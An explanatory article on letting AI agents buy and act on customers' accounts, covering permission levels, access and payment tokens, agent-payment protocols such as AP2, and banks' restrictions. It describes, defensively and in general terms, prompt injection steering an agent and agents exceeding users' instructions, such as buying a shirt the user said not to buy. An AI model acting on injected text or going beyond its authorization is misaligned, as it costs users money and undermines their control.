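# Letting AI Agents Buy and Act on Customers' Accounts: Safety, Liability and Design

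## What it means for an AI agent to act on a customer's account

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It can open web pages, fill in forms and send commands to other software. Businesses now let agents do things that once required a customer to use a website or call centre, such as placing an order, cancelling a subscription, changing a flight or issuing a refund. Technology companies also offer the public agents that shop and deal with businesses on the user's behalf.

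An account action is any step that changes a customer's money, orders, bookings, subscriptions or settings. Sending a replacement for a late parcel is an account action, while telling the customer that the parcel is late only gives information. To take an account action, an agent needs transactional permission, which combines technical access (a login, a card, a connection to the booking system) with legal authority from someone to use it. An agent can have more access than authority. A person who hands over a password gives the agent the means to do everything the account allows, even if the person only meant it to check a delivery date. Much of the argument over these products concerns that gap: how much permission a customer can safely give, who bears the loss when an agent exceeds it or uses it badly, and whether a shop has to deal with an agent at all.

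### Whose agent it is

A traveller asks for an earlier flight in the chat window on an airline's website. The airline's AI agent looks up the booking, finds a seat on the morning flight and moves the traveller to it. This is a company's agent, meaning one that a business runs to serve its own customers.

A customer's agent is an AI agent that a person uses to act on other companies' services. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a "dot", OpenAI's personal agent, finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The shop neither built nor controls the agent, and may not know that it is dealing with one.

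A different party grants permission in each case. The airline already holds the booking, so it alone decides what its agent may change, and the passenger doesn't have to connect any accounts. The dot starts with no access, so its user has to give it access to an inbox, a shop account and perhaps a card. The dot also involves another company, the agent provider, which is the company that builds or operates the agent. Here the agent provider is OpenAI, whose software handles the purchase although OpenAI is neither the buyer nor the seller of the television.

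Some products look like a customer's agent but are a company's agent. A person can tell Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to buy something, much as they would tell a personal shopper. But Alexa could only shop on Amazon, as Fortune (2026) noted when comparing it with newer agents. For shopping, it is therefore a company's agent, because Amazon runs it and it sells what Amazon sells.

### Four levels of permission

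Agent providers use different names for their settings, but most of these settings fall into four levels. The television refund passes through the first three.

To spot the price drop, the agent has to read the receipt in the user's inbox. Reading changes nothing on any account, but it exposes whatever else is in the inbox, including medical letters and bank statements. It also exposes the agent to prompt injection, which is text that someone has placed where an agent will read it, written to make the agent follow them instead of its user. A chatbot with no access to the inbox has neither problem. Providers therefore treat reading as an action that can require the user's permission. OpenAI's help page *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a strictest setting, under which ChatGPT asks before reading from a connected app, and a looser one, under which it reads freely but asks before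 making changes. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, similarly lets users choose whether its personal agent, Muse, can only read their email or can also send it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

At the second level, the agent prepares an action but doesn't complete it. It drafts a refund claim without submitting it, or fills a basket without placing the order. The user can still discard the work, but the agent has now made choices, such as which product to buy, which delivery option to use or how much to claim. The user usually sees the results of those choices and not the alternatives, so a poor choice can look like the only option. Preparing an action can also disclose personal information, because a shop may receive a home address typed into its form before anyone has bought anything. In Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's extension that lets its model Claude operate a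 web browser, Claude asks again before entering potentially sensitive information into a page, even where the user has granted ongoing permission for the site.

The third level is per-action approval, in which the customer confirms each purchase or account change before the agent carries it out. At this level, a mistake can cost money that the customer may struggle to get back. OpenAI considers whether an action is hard to undo, affects other services or exposes sensitive information when deciding whether it may need extra review, and it lists purchases among its examples. The protection at this level depends on the customer's attention. It can fail if the customer approves the wrong item without noticing, or if the agent does something other than what the approval screen described.

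With standing permission, the fourth level, the customer authorizes actions in advance within limits such as an amount, a category or a period. A household might let an agent reorder paper towels whenever they run low, up to $30 a month. Nobody reviews each order before it goes through, so a misunderstanding that would have caused one wrong purchase under per-action approval can repeat until it reaches the limit or someone reads the card statement. Anthropic tells users to grant ongoing permission only for sites they trust completely, and warns that Claude may take unintended actions across such a site. OpenAI attaches a similar warning to its broadest setting, "Allow all actions", and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu, though it may be available for an individual app.

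An agent can operate at different levels for different actions. Under OpenAI's "Allow low-risk actions" setting, minor steps go ahead without a prompt, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused. A provider's promise that the customer approves every purchase therefore doesn't cover other account actions. Cancelling an insurance policy or giving up a cheap fare doesn't go through a checkout, but it can cost the customer more than most purchases.

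### Who takes part in a purchase

An ordinary online card purchase involves four parties: the customer, the merchant, the card issuer and the card network. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card, and it accepts or declines the payment. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the issuer and the merchant's bank and sets the rules for disputes. When an agent buys for the customer, the agent provider is also involved, and often a payments company such as Stripe.

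None of them sees the whole purchase. The customer sees only what the agent shows. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI's payment feature, ChatGPT Wallet, shows the customer the items and the total before approval and a record afterwards. The agent need not show the offers it considered but rejected.

The agent provider can see far more, including the customer's request and the pages the agent visited. Meta says its agent, Muse, can use passwords and payment methods held in secure storage without reading them. This limits what a misled agent could give away, but it does not by itself keep the rest of the user's data from Meta, which runs the computers. At launch, Meta promised a version for later in 2026 that would prevent the company from seeing inside the user's workspace.

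The merchant receives an order, a delivery address and a payment, but often no real card number, because the newer services pay with a payment token (a substitute for the card number) or a one-time card. It also doesn't receive the customer's instruction to the agent. If the customer asked for the blue jacket and the agent ordered the black one, the merchant has a valid order for a black jacket. The merchant still has the seller's responsibilities. Under OpenAI's earlier checkout feature, sellers remained the "merchant of record" (the business that officially makes the sale) and kept control of orders, payments and customer relationships, according to Value Added Resource's *Agentic Commerce Race Is On* (2025).

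The issuer typically sees even less than that, only a merchant's name, an amount and a time, with no list of items. From those details alone, an agent's purchase looks the same as any other. Visa's plan for OpenAI's agents would change this at the network by binding card credentials to one particular agent and providing a way to identify it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* adds that Visa would also handle fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks, which are reversals of card payments after a dispute, usually at the merchant's expense. A Visa executive told Fortune that the company was modifying both its tokens and the data it captures, with disputes over agents' purchases in mind.

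Apart from the customer, then, only the agent provider is well placed to compare what the customer asked for with what the agent ordered. When a company runs its own agent, fewer parties are involved, and the company has better records than the customer. The airline holds the chat, the booking and the payment record, while the passenger has at best a copy of the conversation.

### How the products reached this point

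Companies' own agents were the first to act on customers' accounts. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and that it managed refunds and returns. Customers could use the assistant through Klarna's app and could still ask for a human. The same month Sierra, a start-up that builds service agents for other businesses, presented agents that could upgrade a subscription in a client's customer database or manage a furniture delivery in its order system. With such agents the business, not the customer, decides whether an employee must review a refund before it goes out.

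Customers began buying through a general-purpose chatbot on a large scale on 29 September 2025, when OpenAI opened Instant Checkout to ChatGPT users in the United States, on free and paid plans. As Kahn (2025) described in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, a user who liked a suggested product could press a "Buy" button and confirm the order, shipping and payment details without leaving the chat. It began with Etsy sellers, and OpenAI promised to add more than a million Shopify merchants. The user had to agree explicitly to each step, so this was a strict form of per-action approval. The software had little freedom because the user picked the product and ChatGPT passed the order along.

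On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough. It let merchants use their own checkouts and shifted its own efforts to helping people find products. TechInformed found that OpenAI's documentation still described Instant Checkout as available to approved partners. In June, OpenAI and Visa announced their plan for agents that could, in principle, pay wherever Visa is accepted, with spending caps and merchant restrictions that users would set. The plan had no launch date at that point.

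Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Unlike a checkout button, Muse keeps working after its user has closed the app, and it can browse, fill in forms and negotiate. It is for people aged 18 and over, as ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported, and it is free for most uses, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month. Muse asks its user before it makes a purchase or sends an email. A separate system called Sentinel also decides whether to allow an action, block it or send it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). When Muse reached the UK in November, each purchase still needed its own approval, even if the shopper had already connected the store and saved a way to pay, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

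*Introducing dots* announced OpenAI's answer to Muse on 29 September, three weeks after Muse's American launch. Dots are also always-on agents, each with its own computer in the cloud. On personal accounts, they were at first available only to subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed this limit to the computing power dots need and a wish to learn how people would use them.

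On 13 November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, giving Dots a built-in way to pay. Pro subscribers in the United States could use it if they were 18 or older and had a US-issued card from one of the three companies. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that every purchase requires a security check, such as a fingerprint or face scan, as well as the user's approval.

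On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended Dots to subscribers worldwide on ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, and made them available across its plans in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. It extended the Wallet only to Plus subscribers in the United States, and the user still approves every purchase, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026). A Plus subscriber in London can therefore have a dot that looks for a cheaper television but cannot pay for it through the Wallet. Most ChatGPT users have no dot, because only nearly 100 million of the service's about 1.2 billion weekly users were paying by the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). For people who pay nothing, Muse is more accessible than Dots in the countries where Meta offers it.

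As of early December 2026, both Muse and ChatGPT Wallet stop at the third level for purchases. OpenAI intends to go further. In a statement that Steele quotes, it expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, approving them in advance within limits on spending, category or time period.

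## How an agent is given the means to act and pay

An AI agent buying a television has no shop account or money of its own, so its user has to lend it both. How much can go wrong depends largely on how the user does this. The simplest way is to let the agent work in a browser where the user is already logged in. A more careful way is to have the service issue an access token, a code that works only for certain functions and that the user can cancel. To let the agent pay, the user can give it a payment token that doesn't work above a set amount or outside one shop. A single purchase often combines two of these methods.

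### Logins, access tokens and payment tokens

When a person signs in to a website, the site places a small file, the session cookie, in the browser. The browser returns the cookie with every later request, and the site treats whoever sends it as the customer. An agent that controls the browser therefore doesn't need the password. It reads each page, then clicks and types as a person would. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could navigate websites and place orders this way, according to Maginative's *OpenAI launches in-chat Shopping for ChatGPT*.

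An agent that uses the customer's logged-in browser can work on almost any site, because the shop doesn't have to build anything. But the site usually can't give the agent less power than the customer has, so the agent can also change the address, reorder with the card on file or close the account. Some sites ask for a password or a code before sensitive changes. Agent providers add their own prompts, which help only if the provider's software recognizes the risky step. If the same browser is logged in to the customer's email, an attacker who controls the agent can also request password resets from other services and read the replies.

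OAuth, a standard that many websites use, lets a customer give an outside application limited access to an account. The agent provider sends the customer to the service's own login page, so the agent never receives the password. That page lists the functions the agent is requesting, such as reading or placing orders. If the customer agrees, the service issues an access token. The agent includes the token in each request, and the service refuses anything outside the agreed functions. The customer can revoke the token later without changing the password.

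However, these permissions cover functions rather than tasks. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a customer tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The customer may have approved checkout weeks earlier, so the agent can still present a valid access token. If it orders the shirt anyway, the retailer completes the sale because it receives a valid token and can't see the instruction not to buy, which stayed in the agent provider's system.

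A payment token limits the payment itself. A card network or payments company issues the token and refuses any charge that breaks the token's conditions. An attacker who steals a token worth up to $100 at one shop can't spend it at another, and doesn't learn the real card number. The token doesn't limit other account actions, so an agent with a $100 token and a logged-in session can still cancel a $2,000 holiday.

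| Method | What limits the agent from outside | What an error or attack exposes | How the customer ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-in browser | Any extra checks the site makes | The whole account, any card stored there, and other sites open in that browser | Sign out of all sessions |
| OAuth access token | The functions the service agreed to | Every permitted function, whatever the current task | Revoke the token at the service |
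| Restricted payment token | Amount, merchant or expiry date | Money up to the limit, where the token works | Cancel it or let it expire |

When an agent has several ways to pay, the least restricted one determines how much it can spend. Suppose a customer gives an agent a token capped at $100 and also logs it in to a shop that has the customer's card saved. The cap doesn't stop the agent from paying with the saved card at the shop's checkout. Removing that card could protect the customer more than lowering the cap would.

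### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the system behind Instant Checkout, in September 2025. It sets rules for the messages that an agent, a shop and a payment processor (the company that handles the shop's card payments) send one another. The protocol has two parts, one for running the checkout and one for turning a card into a restricted token.

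In OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, a purchase starts when ChatGPT asks the shop's server to open a checkout session with the chosen items. The shop replies with prices and delivery options, so the total comes from the shop, not the language model. The customer chooses a delivery option and a card, then confirms. OpenAI sends the card details to the shop's payment processor, along with an allowance that limits their use. The processor stores the card and returns a token. ChatGPT passes the token to the shop, which uses it to charge the card through the processor.

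The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* page gives a sample request whose allowance permits one payment of up to US$100 to one merchant, for one checkout session, before a stated date. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant and its processor remain responsible for refunds and chargebacks.

In Stripe's version, the Shared Payment Token, the agent provider creates a token from the customer's saved payment method for a particular seller, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The seller can charge the token without receiving the card number, and the provider can revoke it before it expires. Other processors have built their own versions, some with missing features. Worldpay's version supports only guest card payments and doesn't offer 3DS, the step in which a bank asks the cardholder to confirm an online payment. After a customer confirms a payment in ChatGPT, the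 bank therefore doesn't ask them to confirm it again through 3DS.

The allowance refers to a checkout session instead of listing the goods, and the shop's server holds the session's contents. If ChatGPT put the wrong kettle in the basket and the customer didn't notice, the token would pay for it as long as the price was within the limit.

OpenAI now offers its in-chat payment sheet only to selected marketplaces, as a beta, and recommends that other developers of ChatGPT plugins send buyers to their own sites.

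### How ChatGPT Wallet makes a purchase

Shops can accept payments from ChatGPT Wallet without adopting a new protocol, because its payment token takes the form of a card. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the token has its own card number, security code and expiry date. The user adds a real card once. For each purchase, the card network issues a token only after the user has approved the order and passed a security check. The agent then pays with the token through the shop's existing checkout, and the charge appears on the real card.

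The order of these steps protects the user. A dot that has read a malicious web page has no Wallet number to pay with until the user approves a purchase. After approval, the risk depends on how strictly the network limits the new number to the approved shop and total. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that each approval also leaves a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. That record could later help show that a dot bought something else.

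A dot that uses an ordinary checkout also has to get past the shop's defences against bots and fraud. Retailers have spent years blocking automated buyers, and their fraud software may decline a legitimate order or cancel it afterwards. OpenAI has published guidance for shops alongside the Wallet and is working with the fraud-detection firms Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd so that their systems recognize purchases by agents.

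### How Visa and Mastercard identify agents and limit them

In its guidance, OpenAI asks shops to recognize Web Bot Auth, a method for checking who sent an automated request. The agent provider publishes a public key and keeps the matching secret key, which its agent uses to sign each request. The shop's firewall checks the signature with the public key. A bot that falsely claims to be a ChatGPT agent can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

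Visa and Mastercard have built on the same method. Under the Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa published in October 2025, an agent's signature is valid on only one website and for a short time, so nobody can copy it and use it elsewhere. The signed request also shows whether the agent intends to browse or pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and issues "agentic tokens", which tie a customer's card to a particular agent so that the bank can distinguish that agent's payments from those the customer makes in person.

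These schemes can also enforce limits. Visa has promised required approval steps, according to The American Bazaar, in addition to the spending caps and merchant restrictions in its plan for ChatGPT. A card network can enforce a spending limit even if the agent malfunctions, because the payment passes through the network as well as the agent provider's software. But a network that receives no list of items can't check whether the agent bought the right thing, such as shoes in the right size.

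A valid signature doesn't show that the customer wants the purchase. If an attacker has misled a dot through prompt injection, the dot's requests still come from OpenAI's software and carry OpenAI's signature.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a record of what the customer agreed to buy. Google announced it in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. That first version used an intent mandate for the customer's request, a cart mandate for the final basket and a separate payment mandate, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two types of mandate. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, and the group's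 working groups will continue work on the specification.

A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a customer has authorized. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that secret key and that the text hasn't changed since. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the shop's payment processor, the card network and the credential provider, which is the wallet or other company that supplies the customer's card. Either mandate can be "closed", meaning it covers one finished basket, or "open", meaning it sets conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find.

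When the customer is present, the agent fills a basket, and the shop signs it to confirm the items and the price. The agent then drafts the checkout and payment mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows them to the customer and asks for approval. AP2 doesn't allow a language model to run this screen, because a misled agent could display one purchase and obtain a signature for another. Once the customer approves, the trusted surface signs the closed mandates. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The shop checks the checkout mandate against its own basket and starts the payment.

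If the customer will be away when the agent buys, the agent must first repeat back its understanding of what to buy. The customer approves a set of conditions, and the trusted surface signs open mandates that contain the agent's public key. When the agent later finds a suitable basket, it writes closed mandates and signs them with its secret key. The shop and the credential provider receive both sets of mandates and must check that the purchase meets the customer's conditions. A thief who copied the open mandates couldn't use them without the agent's secret key. A shop that isn't sure it can meet the request can bring the customer back to confirm.

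No single company has to see the whole transaction. The shop can verify that the customer allowed these items to be bought from it. The credential provider and the network can verify the amount, the payee and the card without receiving a list of the goods. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout. Both mandates contain the same hash, a short code that is computed from the signed basket and would change if anyone altered the basket, so an investigator can match the two mandates in a dispute. The shop and the processor also return signed receipts.

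The same record can include the seller's commitment. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, the checkout mandate must include the seller's signed terms, so the signature on the buyer's side also covers the seller's signature.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows two ways of signing a customer's approval. In the first, the signature comes from a digital credential that an outside issuer, such as a bank, has given the customer. In the second, the agent provider signs with its own key after its app has obtained the customer's consent. The second is simpler for the customer, but each shop has to decide which providers to trust, because a valid signature proves only that the provider vouched for the customer's approval.

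### How a company's own agent acts

A company's agent works inside the company's own systems, but the language model usually can't change an order or send a refund directly. Instead, the model writes a request in a format the company's programmers have set, such as "issue refund" followed by an order number, an amount and a reason. Programmers call this function calling. Ordinary software then either carries out the request or rejects it.

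Suppose a shop lets its agent refund up to $100. A customer writes that a $45 kettle arrived broken, and the model requests a refund. The software first checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, using the login and not a name the model supplies. It then checks that the order is recent enough and that the shop hasn't already refunded it. Lastly, it checks that the amount is no more than the customer paid and is within the $100 limit. If all the checks pass, the software sends the money and reports the result to the model, which tells the customer. A request above the limit goes to an employee.

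The shop could instead write "never refund more than $100" in the model's instructions. The model would usually comply, but the instructions and the customer's messages both reach it as text, and it has no fixed procedure for putting the instructions first. A customer who tells a moving story or pretends to be a manager may persuade it to request a $900 refund. A software limit would block that refund whatever the customer wrote, because $900 is more than $100.

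AP2's designers reached the same conclusion about customers' agents. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It therefore requires companies to check mandates with deterministic code, which always gives the same answer to the same input. It also suggests putting the agent's signing key behind such code, so that the model can request a signature but can't produce one itself.

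A software rule still depends on the facts it receives. The kettle's price comes from the shop's database, but the claim that it arrived broken comes from the customer, through the model. If the software accepts whatever reason the model enters, the model in effect decides who qualifies for a refund. A limit on each refund still permits ten refunds of $99 unless the software also limits the total. A mistake in the code, unlike a model's error, will recur every time the same case comes up.

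### A mandate for running shoes

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes, size 42, for at most $150, and then goes offline. Under the current version of AP2, the customer would approve two open mandates. AP2's documentation works through a similar purchase of sneakers, and its fields would look like this for the running shoes:

| Mandate | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Type | Open checkout mandate, version 1 |
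| Checkout | Acceptable items | The product code and title of each pair the agent may buy |
| Checkout | Quantity | 1 |
| Checkout | Allowed merchants | The shops the agent may use |
| Payment | Type | Open payment mandate, version 1 |
| Payment | Amount range | US dollars, maximum 15,000 cents |
| Payment | Allowed payees | The same shops |
| Payment | Reference | A hash linking it to the checkout mandate |
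| Both | Agent's key | The public key of the agent that may use the mandate |
| Both | Issue and expiry times | For example, valid for 24 hours |

The customer can also restrict the payment to one card. But AP2's standard conditions have no field for "running shoes" or for size, so the agent has to turn both into a list of exact products before the customer approves anything. The size then appears only in a product code. In the documentation's example, the code ends in "womens_9_0", while the title in the open mandate is only "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". If a screen displayed only the title, the customer would have to approve the shoes without seeing their size.

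Developers can define new conditions, such as a size field, but the company checking the mandate has to understand them. AP2 treats an unknown condition as a failed check, so a shop that didn't recognize the size field would reject the purchase or ask the customer to confirm it.

If the agent chooses a $190 pair, the credential provider compares 19,000 cents with the maximum of 15,000 and must refuse to issue a payment token. It must refuse whether the agent misread the price or followed an instruction hidden in a product review. A $145 pair with $10 delivery would also fail, because the limit applies to the whole payment. The shop must reject a pair that isn't on the list, and also a basket with two pairs.

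A $140 pair of shoes passes the mandate's checks if its product code is on the list, the merchant is approved and the amount is within the $150 limit. It passes even if the sole comes off within a month or another shop sells the same pair for $90. An attacker could also have used prompt injection to get the pair onto the list before the customer signed. AP2 is designed to limit the damage when an agent chooses badly, to $150 for one purchase under this mandate.

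The checks can even enforce a mistake. If the agent copied the product code for size 41 into the mandate, the shop would have to accept the 41 and reject the 42 that the customer wanted. Units can also cause errors. AP2 defines the amount range in cents, but one example in its documentation gives the maximum as 100.50. A credential provider that read a maximum of 15,000 cents as 15,000 dollars would allow payments up to a hundred times the intended limit.

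A second order is harder to stop. After buying one pair, a faulty agent might use the same mandate to buy another $140 pair at a different approved shop. AP2 forbids this, but the rule applies mainly to the agent's own software. The specification says credential providers and card networks "must" check the amount, but only that they "may" reject the overlapping purchase. If they don't reject it, the customer could pay $280 under a mandate for one pair at $150.

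The same fields can express a standing permission. For the household that wants paper towels for up to $30 a month, the payment mandate would allow one purchase a month of up to $30, perhaps twelve times, with a total budget of $360. Someone has to keep count of the purchases, because a single request for $30 doesn't show whether the agent has already bought towels that month. Even if software can enforce such limits, that doesn't establish how well they protect people in practice.

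### What a signed record proves

If the customer complains about the $140 shoes, an investigator can use the mandates and receipts together to show that the holder of a particular key approved these conditions, that nobody has altered them since, and that the purchase met them. The mandates would help an honest shop whose customer denied approving the shoes, as well as a customer whose agent bought a pair that wasn't on the list. Card-network rules and the law, not the signature, determine who bears the loss.

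The mandates don't contain the conversation that led to them. AP2 keeps the customer's prompts from the shop and the payment companies to protect privacy. If the customer asked for cushioned shoes for a marathon and the agent listed flat track shoes, the signed record includes only the track shoes. A mandate is evidence that someone approved what was on the screen, but not that the customer read it or that it matched what they had asked for. AP2's documentation therefore claims too much when it describes mandates as "non-repudiable proof of intent".

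AP2 would do more to protect the customer who told an agent to find a shirt and not buy it. That customer would have no reason to approve a mandate, so a shop that required one from every agent would refuse the order. But if the shop also accepts orders through a logged-in browser or an old access token, the agent could buy the shirt without a mandate, and the lack of one wouldn't prove that the customer had forbidden the purchase.

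Fortune describes a way to preserve more of the original instruction. The agent provider would keep the customer's request and translate it into limits that other companies can enforce. For the shirt, these might let the agent search for 15 minutes but not buy anything or pass purchasing power to another agent. The customer would approve the limits before the agent started. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user has delegated authority to an agent. It would not expressly require companies to link the customer's instruction to the shop's and the payment service's records.

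## The main views on how much agents should be allowed to do

Amazon has a shopping tool that can watch a product's price and buy it once the price falls low enough. The customer sets the conditions beforehand, giving the tool standing permission to buy. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* describes how two of the broadcaster's journalists tested it. Meta's Muse has less freedom because it asks its user before every purchase. Yet according to Steele, Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse from shopping on its site.

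Arguments about AI agents often combine two disputes. One is about how much an agent may do before it has to ask. The other is about whether the company that runs a service or the customer who uses it decides which agents may act on it. Amazon's objection to Muse, for example, can't simply be that Muse buys without asking. Settling one dispute doesn't settle the other. A bank could let its own agent move money without asking and still block every outside agent. A civil liberties lawyer could defend a customer's right to choose an agent and still want that agent to ask before it spends anything.

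### The case for standing permission

OpenAI expects ChatGPT Wallet's users to move to standing permission eventually, and promises "enhanced safeguards" when they do. The statement Steele quotes mentions biometric checks and clear records of authorization. With standing permission, a fingerprint would presumably confirm a set of limits once, rather than each order.

Rubail Birwadker, Visa's global head of growth, told Axios that the company's joint payment system with OpenAI could end up feeling like Apple Pay. The two companies also have in mind purchases that few people would want to confirm one by one. For instance, OpenAI's coding agents could buy more computing power as they work, within limits the user has set. American Express's *The next generation of commerce* similarly describes agents that book flights, restock a business's inventory and "complete payments autonomously".

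These companies accept that customers need a reason to trust such an agent. A Visa executive told Fortune that going from recommending products to buying them "just requires a whole different level of trust", and that this trust comes from the infrastructure, the security and the rules. The argument is that a spending limit guarantees protection in a way that a person's attention can't. A customer who approves every order can still approve a $300 mistake on a busy day, but a payment token capped at $30 will block that charge even while the customer is asleep.

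Saving time is a stronger reason to let agents buy without approval for some purchases than for others. At a symposium held in autumn 2025 by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, participants expected agents to spare people hours of reading search results and product reviews. The group's white paper, *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), gives the example of an agent that knows a family's health needs, compares thousands of reviews and buys the right dental floss. But an agent that finds the floss and then asks for approval still saves most of that time. Standing permission to buy helps most when the customer can't answer quickly, such as when a fare drops at 3 a.m., or when purchases are small and frequent.

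Letting an agent place orders within set limits, without asking each time, could also help people who find forms hard, such as those with poor eyesight or limited English. If they have to approve every order, they must read another form each time, which is part of the work they wanted to avoid. A relative could instead help them set sensible limits once. But the same people may also be slow to notice a wrong charge on a statement, so the limits would have to be tight.

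The argument is different for a company's agent because the business is often risking its own money. A shop that lets its agent refund a $45 kettle knows what a wrong refund costs and can decide how many it can afford. If an employee had to approve every refund from an assistant as busy as Klarna's, customers would again have to wait in a queue. Customers therefore benefit when the agent can act alone, while the company carries most of the risk.

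That reasoning doesn't cover everything a company's agent can do. Sierra's agents, for example, could upgrade a customer's subscription, and the customer pays for the upgrade, not the business. A company's willingness to risk $45 of its own money doesn't entitle it to risk the customer's. It makes sense for the customer to approve an upgrade, however confident the company is in its software.

### The case for asking first

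Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC in October 2026 that "we strongly believe there should be a human in the loop" before money leaves an account, according to *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026). The bank is limiting agents' access to deposit accounts while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that the bank is also working with agent providers so that customers can trace money that an agent has moved.

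Moynihan was talking about money leaving a bank account, where the case for asking is stronger than for a card purchase in a shop. A completed bank transfer is often hard to recover and can be far larger than a typical shopping order, whereas the buyer of an unwanted jacket can return it or dispute the charge.

Even for shopping, customer approval can catch poor choices that a spending limit can't. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of asking an agent to find and buy the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old. A card network can enforce the $500 limit, but nobody can write a payment rule for "best", or for whether the laptop will run the software the child's school requires. The customer may not think to mention the software until they see a particular laptop. Approval lets them compare the agent's choice with what they meant before the agent buys it.

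JPMorganChase argues for matching safeguards to what an agent can do, with lighter controls for agents that can only read. It wants robust controls for agents that process text from untrusted sources, have access to sensitive data and can act on the outside world, a combination engineers call the "lethal trifecta". Most shopping agents that can pay meet all three conditions, since they read product pages written by strangers, know the customer's address and place orders. Besides human approval, JPMorganChase calls for controls that operate at the moment an agent acts, and for complete records that show any tampering.

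Some banks set stricter limits than requiring a customer's approval. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to a customer's account or make transactions inside its digital banking service, even if the customer would approve each one. It does allow certain approved companies to read account information. Sunil reports that many banks are considering read-only access for agents, much like the access they already give to budgeting services such as Quicken. An agent with read-only access could warn a customer about an overdraft but couldn't move money to prevent it.

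It is unclear how much trouble agents have caused at banks. Axios, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in October 2026 that banks had detected agents acting beyond their users' instructions. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) gives the example of agents contacting customer service on a user's behalf. Morgan Stanley, which is blocking outside agents, said it had seen no "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, gets a daily count of blocked agents and described the number as small. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Schwab blocks Muse dozens of times a week. None of the banks has published losses, so their argument is mainly about what an agent could do with a login.

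Surveys suggest that most customers would side with the banks for now. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* reports that only one consumer in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. In a Visa survey cited by KSL, 23% of American consumers trusted generative AI to handle their payments. Research by Visa and the polling firm Morning Consult found that people want approval or other guardrails before an agent pays, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. These figures are a good reason to make approval the default. They are a poor measure of danger, because most respondents have probably never used such an agent. They also don't show that a service should forbid standing permission for the minority who want it.

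### Settling who pays before agents spread

Robinhood, an investment app, offers agent accounts that keep the money separate from the customer's other funds, set limits and include a switch to stop the agent. The customer still bears the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. A customer could therefore have every technical limit that OpenAI or Visa proposes and still pay for the agent's mistakes. Consumer advocates have focused more on who pays for those mistakes than on how often an agent should ask for approval.

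The National Consumer Law Center (2026), a non-profit that works for low-income consumers, wants customers to keep, "at a minimum", their existing rights to dispute unauthorized charges and errors when an agent is involved. Those rights come from the Truth in Lending Act, which covers credit cards, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers debit cards and other electronic payments from bank accounts. In its letter of 14 August to Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Financial Services, the center also asks Congress to reject safe harbours. These are rules that protect a company from liability if it follows certain practices, and the center argues that they would move the cost of misconduct from financial institutions that can control the risk to consumers who can't.

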